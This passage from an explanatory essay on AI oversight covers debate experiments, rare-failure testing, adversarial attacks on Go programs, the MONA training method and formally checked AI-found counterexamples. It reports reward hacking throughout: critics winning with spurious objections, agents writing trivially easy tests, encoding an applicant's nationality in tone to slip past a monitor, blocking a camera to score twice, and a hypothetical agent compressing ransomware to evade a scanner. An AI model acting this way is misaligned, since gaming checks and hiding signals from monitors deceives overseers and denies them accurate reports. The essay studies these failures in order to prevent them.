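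Kenton and colleagues give a less encouraging account of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026). Accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. One key difference, they note, is that the model in that experiment worked on easier problems and could already solve most of them before training. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that manipulates the judge unless developers take steps to prevent it.

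### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without any training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They scored the judgements using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

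| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
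| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that improved, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers about as often as before. A good critic can therefore reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. The first pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so its gain depended partly on the instructions.

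The difference in problem-solving ability did not predict which pairs would improve. The third pair had a larger gap than the first but gained nothing. Improvement depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and whether the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not improve, the judges checked far less themselves once a critic joined, and treated its opinion as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

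Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. On these tasks, one counterexample or inconsistency often settles the question, so a longer line of argument adds little. The result may not hold for questions where the judge can't check the first objection.

### Working together instead of competing

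Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether some of debate's problems come from making the AI systems compete. In their method, two AI systems that disagree work together to find the crux, the premise or step on which their answers depend. Either can switch to the other's answer. If they still disagree, the weaker judge decides. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with a debate in which both sides had to defend their first answers.

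The test covered only questions on which the two systems started with different answers. It also assumed that they were broadly honest, which an overseer worried about deception can't take for granted. Collaboration can itself eliminate a correct answer through what Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". The system with the right answer gives it up, both then support the wrong one, and a weak judge nearly always accepts it. A debate would at least have kept the right answer in front of the judge.

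### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges in experiments with 507 people. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

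Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The difference between the two results supports the idea that an opponent helps people correct their mistakes. But even after hearing both sides, people chose the false statement 42.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

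AI judges started with much higher scores and benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though not by a statistically significant amount. Debate brought no comparable gain in most other settings. The higher starting scores left less room for improvement, so the results don't show that people are better judges overall.

Groups of people did better than individuals when the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the correct answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the correct one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. An overseer who uses a panel of similar judges might therefore record everyone's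 vote before they talk, so that a correct minority view isn't lost.

No debater in these debates was trying to deceive the judge for reasons of its own. *Deception Chess*, a series of informal games that began in 2023, came closer to that situation. In the first game, a player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with three advisers, one honest and two assigned to mislead, and didn't know which to trust. A few positions decide most chess games, so a deceptive adviser can give sound advice nearly all the time and lie only in those. Unlike the judge of a single debate, though, the player can see how earlier advice turned out. One game can't show how often deception succeeds, but a longer series could measure how often the player rejects the honest adviser's best move, and whether requiring advisers to show the opponent's strongest reply makes that less common.

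## Testing for dangerous behaviour that looks unlikely

Before developers release an AI system, they need to know how it will behave in situations it hasn't met yet. They can test only a tiny share of these, and they usually leave out the ones that seem unlikely to arise or unlikely to cause trouble. This is forward pruning, and a false prune can lead them to release a dangerous system.

### What a clean test record rules out

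Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of its uses, and testers draw $n$ cases at random from the same mix of uses. The chance that they see no failures is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so 1,000 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 uses has a 1% chance of appearing in those tests, but would appear about 100 times in ten million uses. Testers would need about 300,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

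Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Random testing can't cover that many queries, so testers also search for failures directly.

### Searching for the most probable failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search that they used on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. In a simulator, a learning program controlled the random parts of each encounter, such as how the pilots flew when they had no instructions to follow. It tried to cause a near collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its reward had three parts:

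- a fixed bonus if the encounter ended in a near collision
- a penalty equal to the aircraft's closest distance if it didn't
- at each step before the end, the logarithm of the probability that a model of ordinary flying gave to the pilots' latest actions

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a path that ends in a near collision is

$$R_E+\log\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

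$R_E$ is the bonus, $x_t$ is what the program chose at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at that point. The distance penalty steers the search towards a failure. Once the search has found one, it can increase the reward only by finding a more probable path.

Lee and colleagues look for the most probable path to failure because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for any driving system to avoid the crash. Designers could do little with a long list of such accidents, but a probable failure is worth fixing.

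The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Ordinary random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate. They drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search can find faults that matter outside the simulator.

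The reward ranks failures that depend on several improbable events last, however much harm they would do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish between degrees of failure. Suppose a path with a probability of 1 in a million ends with two aircraft passing 400 feet apart, and a path with a probability of 1 in 100 million ends in a direct collision. Both earn the same bonus, so the search ranks the more probable path higher. If the collision would do 1,000 times as much harm, the less probable path contributes ten times as much expected harm.

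The search may also never try an improbable event, because the program draws its options from the same model of ordinary flying and its settings limit how many it can try at each point. In a search of 2,000 runs, it could try about 320 different options at the first step. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being drawn each time would have about a 3% chance of being among them. The simulator also had perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so no amount of searching could have found a near collision caused by a faulty reading or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. A clean result wouldn't reveal either kind of generation failure.

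### Estimating rates that tests can't reach

A test that records only pass or fail discards information about how close the system came to failing. Jones and colleagues recover some of it by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when given that query. A query can have a small but real chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model refused it in the test. Their forecasting method has four steps:

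1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query.
2. Convert each one to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number of queries needed to meet one that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 for the worst query in 100, and 1 in 1,000 for the worst query in 1,000. Extending the line gives about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000. Many queries with low probabilities can also add up to a high chance of at least one failure.

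Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

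The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down. When no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the forecast of the bad answer's highest probability in the larger set of prompts was off by 0.14 on average. This is accurate enough to be a useful warning, though answers to such questions may not predict what a model would do in a real task.

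The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same mix as the queries the system receives in use, and that the ten highest scores show the shape of the extreme tail. A new kind of user or a determined attacker could make the first assumption false. Testers must also define the behaviour in advance, so the method does not cover dangers that nobody has thought to measure.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events in very small models. They chose single words or word fragments that a model would output for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples, then limited each estimation method to roughly 65,000 samples.

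Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then gives each one it finds less weight the more the search favoured it. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than normal, a success on it counts as one thousandth of a success. With correct weights, the estimate of the output's probability is right on average, but a search that finds no such input gives an estimate of zero.

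The other approach, activation extrapolation, uses the model's internal activity and doesn't need to find a success. The better version splits the activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 samples into more than four billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

On the largest model, the best importance-sampling method had a typical error of about a factor of 5, compared with 9 for the recombining method and 14 for giving every output the same estimate. (These factors are converted from the squared logarithmic errors that Wu and Hilton report.) All these errors are lower than a tester would get, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a tester wouldn't know.

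*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombining method tended to give estimates that were too high. The paper added a third method, which reaches a rare event through a series of easier stages. For example, if one sample in ten passes each of nine stages, the event has a probability of one in a billion. This method was less biased overall, but it sometimes gave severe underestimates.

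Which method is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombining method did better because its errors were usually overestimates. They suggest that auditors testing for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates.

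None of this shows that anyone can estimate how often a large model would carry out a dangerous plan, which takes many steps instead of one word. For a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, Wu and Hilton suggest defining a set of inputs broad enough to include, with some small probability, anything the model might meet in use, and estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. Testers wouldn't have to guess what triggers the bad behaviour, but someone would still have to define the inputs and the catastrophe precisely.

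### Go programs in unfamiliar positions

An opponent can make a rare situation common by steering towards it. Go is a good test of what happens then, because the best Go programs are far stronger than people, yet people can recognise some of the programs' mistakes.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones that made no real difference to positions from recorded games, then checked whether the Go program KataGo chose a losing move or badly misread who was ahead. The table shows how often they found at least one position in a game that caused such an error, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself.

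| Positions KataGo searched | Games with a losing move | Games with a badly wrong evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 68% | 58% |

In one example, KataGo could capture a large group of stones. After the researchers added two irrelevant stones, it saved four of its own stones instead. This was a false prune, because its prior for the capture was so low that searching 50 positions didn't reveal how good the move was. The wrong evaluations in the last column are misjudgements. For most of the losing moves, the published results don't show which kind of error was responsible.

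Amateurs could usually see the mistakes. Three amateur players agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of 100 sampled examples. KataGo's network seemed to rely too heavily on the most recent move. When Lan and colleagues averaged its move probabilities over two different orders of the same moves, attacks that added one stone against the network playing without search succeeded in 58% of games instead of 84%. Showing a reviewer the same case in two equivalent forms might catch similar errors.

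These positions came from editing the board, so they might never have come up in KataGo's games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that beats KataGo in complete games with legal moves. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million. Amateurs can still beat the attacker because it is poor at ordinary Go.

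Misjudgement seems to be the main cause of these losses. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. Searching ten million positions should be enough to examine a capture that close, so a low prior is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But KataGo lost less often when it searched more, which suggests that pruning contributed. If the program evaluates the ring as safe, its search will probably spend little time on the moves that threaten it.

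Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before, although players had used KataGo widely since 2019. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, without computer help, beat a leading KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

### Defences that stop only the known attack

KataGo's developer responded with the blind-spot training described earlier, starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new networks, which searched only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

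In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. They trained KataGo through nine rounds against an attacker that kept improving. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
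|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker from the same training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
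| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks require more resources, and extra search almost eliminated the separately trained attacker's wins. But each defended program still lost often to at least one new attack, usually another version of the ring. People find these versions about equally easy to handle, while the networks responded to them as new problems. Passing a repeat of the test that exposed a failure is therefore weak evidence that developers have fixed the underlying fault.

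### Finding a different kind of failure

Once a search for failures has found one that works reliably, it tends to keep finding the same one. Wang and colleagues' first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained again, and the second attacker learned to capture rings of KataGo's stones. If they had stopped after the first result, they would have missed a much more serious weakness.

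Starting the search from a different point can also make a new discovery more likely. Tseng and colleagues found the attack without a ring by starting from an early version of the attacker, which had not yet learned to use rings. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. But the separately trained attacker began from the same early version and still ended up using a ring, so a different starting point does not guarantee a new discovery.

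Testers can also reserve some tests for unlikely cases. Suppose they divide a system's uses into 100 kinds, one of which makes up only 1 use in 100,000. If they allocate 1,000 tests in proportion to use, they have a 1% chance of testing that kind. Reserving 200 of the tests, two for each kind, guarantees that they test it. This only slightly weakens the limit they can put on the overall failure rate, because 800 tests on ordinary uses without a failure still put it below about 0.37%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

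The reserved tests must be spread across kinds of situation, because drawing more cases at random from normal use would mostly repeat the ordinary tests. Two tests per kind will reliably catch only a failure that happens almost every time. If the system fails in one in ten cases of the rare kind, two tests have a 19% chance of revealing it. The reserved tests will also miss the failure if nobody has listed the kind of situation where it occurs.

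### Weighting by harm

Adaptive stress testing could take severity into account with a small change to its reward. If $H$ is the harm a failure would cause, adding its logarithm to the bonus gives

$$R_E+\log H+\log\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

The search would then look for the failure with the largest product of harm and probability. In the earlier example, the direct collision would rank above the near miss, because its harm is 1,000 times greater and its probability only 100 times smaller. Lee and colleagues didn't test this version, so how well it would work in practice is unknown.

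The product is only as accurate as the two estimates used to calculate it. Forecasts of rare behaviour can easily be wrong by a factor of 50, which is enough to change the order in that example. For the worst outcomes, a tester could use the high end of the plausible range, as Parulekar and Liu's results suggest. But almost any story that ends in a large enough disaster could then rise to the top of the list, however far-fetched.

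Designers should therefore look more closely at a highly ranked failure, but they shouldn't automatically change the system because of it. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found began when one aircraft suddenly manoeuvred towards another just as they were about to pass. ACAS X could prevent more of these by intervening sooner, but it would also give pilots more unnecessary alerts. Its designers can weigh that trade-off only if the search reports these rare cases.

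## Surprising plans and answers: prior approval and exact checks

When an AI system proposes something that looks wrong, the proposal may be a mistake or a disguised danger, but it may also be better than anything the overseer would have thought of. One policy is to encourage only steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. Where an exact check exists, the overseer can instead ignore how the proposal looks and check the finished result.

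### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns the first policy into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

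Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action for the total reward from that point on:

$$r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T$$

Training can therefore reinforce an action that earns nothing itself but makes a later reward larger. MONA trains each action only on

$$r^I_t+r^A_t$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but training encourages only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

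In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model marked the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem, so easy tests could score as well as thorough ones. Easy tests also made the code simpler to write. Ordinary training favoured them, such as a set that all had the same correct output. Under MONA, the reward for the code did not count towards the choice of tests, so the agent had no reason to make them easy, even if the overseer would not have noticed the trick.

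| Task | Possible hack | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Write correct tests that are too easy | Higher measured reward, but worse code on independent tests | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decisions depended on nationality | About the best score possible without using nationality |
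| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | The agent blocked the camera | The agent pushed in one box |

In the loan task, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent therefore had a lot to gain from passing the nationality on. With ordinary training, it learned to do this through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with suspicion, without mentioning nationality in either summary. The monitor looked for mentions of nationality, so it missed the signal.

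MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could find a longer hack by accident, or pursue one because of goals it acquired elsewhere.

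### What prior approval loses

MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because people couldn't foresee the move's value. The agent might be able to work out such a plan, but training would give it no incentive to carry the plan out. This kind of false prune is especially hard to notice because the trained agent may never propose the plan.

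The loss comes from the overseer's limited foresight. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with perfect approval, MONA produces the best possible policy. If approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better by finding a first step the expert would not have chosen.

The case for accepting the loss starts with the fact that Go, unlike most other tasks, has an exact rule for winning, so a baffling move that wins must be good. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling plan that scores well could be a discovery or an exploit, and people can't always tell which.

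Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that is trained to make money and discovers ransomware. A scanner might catch the malicious code. But if developers used the scanner's results in ordinary training, the agent could learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to do this, even if the overseer has never thought about compression, because compressing the code doesn't look useful to the overseer.

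Whether the price is worth paying depends on the stakes. Suppose a plan that the overseer can't follow has a probability $p$ of being good, with a gain of $G$, and otherwise does harm of $H$. Allowing it is worthwhile on average only if

$$pG>(1-p)H$$

If the gain and the harm are equal, the plan needs to be more likely good than bad. If the harm would be 1,000 times the gain, $p$ has to exceed 99.9%. An overseer will rarely be that confident about a plan it doesn't understand, so rejecting good plans makes sense where a bad one could be catastrophic. Where failures do little harm and are easy to reverse, the same caution rejects good plans unnecessarily. Caution can also be dangerous if the rejected plan would have prevented a disaster, because $G$ is then large too.

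Farquhar and colleagues make a similar distinction. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose failures they thought developers could probably detect and fix. They recommended considering MONA where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and the monitor might miss some.

### Better foresight without seeing the outcome

Much of the camera experiment used ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. A real overseer's approval would be less accurate. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with two simple trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The agent's reward was the difference between their predictions.

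| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released. Heath trained the agent in the last row for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have failed because it had barely begun to learn. Most of the new results come from single runs. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

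An overseer could save more good plans by improving its foresight. It doesn't need to be able to invent a plan itself, because judging one is usually easier. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could also ask a research team or a prediction market how useful a step would be. One risk is that, in the loan task, market traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why.

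Letting the overseer see outcomes removes much of the protection. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed model finish the task after the agent's first step, and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, this time to the fixed model. Seeing outcomes could help an overseer recognise a surprising good plan, but it can also lead the overseer to reward a plan that exploits the measure of success.

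### A counterexample that few people looked for

In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes accept a surprising answer without seeing its value in advance. An important example is the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found a grid arrangement in which the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

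OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. The model's proof shows that, for some fixed $\delta>0$, there are arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for arbitrarily large $n$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof.

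*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes what experts had expected. Most had believed Erdős's conjecture, and Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort therefore went into trying to prove it. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never thought to look for a counterexample. He assumed that a proof would come, because mathematicians had already proved a related conjecture that would follow from this one.

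Even someone looking for a counterexample had reason to abandon the right approach. Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a+bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i^2=-1$. The natural next step is to pick a richer number system and use more and more points from it. Sawin explains that any such system gives essentially the same result as the grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help. The successful construction instead uses a sequence of increasingly complicated systems and keeps the size limit on the points fixed.

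Jacob Tsimerman, an expert, had briefly tried to build a counterexample and had thought of using increasingly complicated systems. The approach was viable, but he dropped it because it looked "very scary", early calculations weren't encouraging, and in his experience such attempts often fail. The model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for counterexamples, and moved quickly through many ideas until it reached the one that worked.

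Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise could have found the counterexample if its members had spent as long looking for it as they later spent studying the proof. Without that proof, they had no particular reason to try. Wood also warns that this success doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. The case is good evidence that a widely shared expectation can hide a correct answer, but we can't infer from it how many surprising proposals are correct.

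### A surprising answer that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns functions built from polynomials. A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the function can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that the function must then be reversible as a whole.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions:

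$$\begin{aligned}F(x,y,z)=\big(&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\&2x-3x^2y-x^3z\big)\end{aligned}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends the points $(0,0,-1/4)$, $(1,-3/2,13/2)$ and $(-1,3/2,13/2)$ to the same place, $(-1/4,0,0)$, so the result alone isn't enough to tell which point it came from. Anyone can check this by substitution. For the second point, the last line gives $2+9/2-13/2=0$.

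Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog *What's new*, calls checking the formula "an extremely quick verification". Finding it was much harder. For a function of this kind, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while each of the function's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the formula. The same count would have given a reviewer good reason to dismiss the idea before seeing the formula, although a short calculation shows that the formula works.

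Mathematicians have since explained the example geometrically, but Tao says one crucial coincidence still lacks a completely satisfactory explanation. Mathematicians could accept the answer before they understood why it worked. Under MONA, by contrast, the overseer would have to see the value of each step before training could encourage it.

The evidence that expectations diverted effort is weaker for this conjecture than for the unit distance problem. A news report quoted by Human Progress says that academics spent decades trying to prove the conjecture. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude a few days after the discovery what mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and asked for a source. A reviewer that relied on Claude's memory would have rejected a correct claim, but Cook's question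 didn't include the formula for Claude to check.

### What an exact check covers

A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions under fixed rules, so it makes no difference how surprising the conclusion is. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified Alpöge's counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry is dated 20 July, and they report that versions for another checker, Lean, appeared the same day.

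The unit distance proof took more work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two earlier theorems. The researchers compared the statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand. An independent version of about 33,000 lines assumes the same theorems. People still have to trust those theorems and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't need to judge whether the argument looks promising.

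Formal checking also helps with proofs that nobody has time to read. The short form of the unit distance proof is only a few pages long, and Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, suspects that fewer people would have been willing to check the details of a longer argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom says people are posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human will read. Readers who dismiss all of these papers may discard correct proofs. A formal version would let them accept a correct proof without reading every page.

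However, relying on formal checks prunes questions that nobody has stated formally. Erdős left some of his problems ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. According to Quanta Magazine, one Google DeepMind team limited its search to problems already written in formal logic. Its agent solved 9 of those 353 problems, but the limit ruled out any solutions it could have found to problems not yet formalized.

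A formal statement can also leave out something people care about. In December 2025, two AI enthusiasts thought a language model had been the first to solve Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, someone else pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Proof checking alone would not have exposed the mistake, because novelty isn't part of the theorem.

Most plans have no formal statement that covers everything that matters. Such a statement would have to define the goal, every unacceptable side effect and how people and machines would respond. The programming task in the MONA experiments shows what can go wrong when the definition is incomplete. Whether code passes a set of tests can be checked exactly, but with ordinary training the agent passed easy tests while writing worse code. A more capable agent might find more such gaps.

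A claim that a plan is safe is also harder to check than a counterexample, because no single case can prove the plan safe. An overseer can check some parts of a plan exactly, such as whether it stays within a spending limit or whether a program can change a protected file, but must use judgement for the rest.

### Giving a surprising plan a limited trial

An overseer who can neither understand a plan nor check it exactly could try a small part of it where the effects can be undone. Farquhar and colleagues describe a related precaution, in which an agent managing a data centre can act freely within fixed limits. Developers might similarly prevent an agent that uses a computer from permanently deleting files.

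A trial is most useful if the overseer first asks the agent to predict what will happen and when. A plan that looks bad at first may need time to work. Anyone who stopped the winning line in Plaskett's puzzle soon after the knight sacrifice would see only a lost piece. A short trial can also make a dangerous plan look safe if the harmful step comes later. And some effects, such as a leak of private data, can't be undone.

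The overseer should also be careful about using trial results as rewards, since the loan experiment shows how an agent can learn to exploit approval based on outcomes. Using a trial to decide about one plan gives the agent less opportunity to learn this, although an agent that expects a trial could still design its plan to pass. Farquhar and colleagues did not test whether reversible trials would recover good plans that approval misses.

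### Asking for an answer to the obvious objection

A short explanation can make an unlikely-looking proposal worth examining. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, with extra weight for surprising ones. It seems to him that the unit distance proof would need fairly few. An expert could investigate the specific idea of using increasingly complicated number systems while keeping their relevant prime factors small, which answers the obvious objection that richer systems give no better result than the grid.

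Farquhar and colleagues let an agent explain an action before the overseer approves it, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. A persuasive explanation could earn approval for a bad action. Wood has a similar concern about mathematics, where it may often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. The overseer should therefore ask for something it can check, such as a calculation or the exact step that refutes the objection. In a debate, a second AI system could then look for a flaw in that reply.

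### Reviewing rejected proposals

Another safeguard is to reconsider some proposals that the first reviewer rejected. Recent mathematics offers indirect evidence that this can work. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems, while a person chooses a few. This gives neglected questions another chance. One success can also justify reopening similar questions. After the unit distance result, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing conjecture by Erdős.

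But a second review can also let bad proposals through. Suppose a reviewer has rejected 1,000 proposals, of which ten were good. A second reviewer who recognises 80% of the good ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones would accept eight good proposals and about 50 bad ones. If an exact check is available, it can remove the bad ones. For plans that could do serious harm, approving all 58 could be much worse than rejecting the ten good ones. A favourable second review should therefore lead to a trial or closer examination rather than count as approval.

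The second reviewer should judge each proposal before seeing the first reviewer's verdict, and should preferably have different blind spots from the first. When there are too many rejected proposals to reconsider them all, the overseer can review a random sample, plus those that came with a checkable answer to the main objection.

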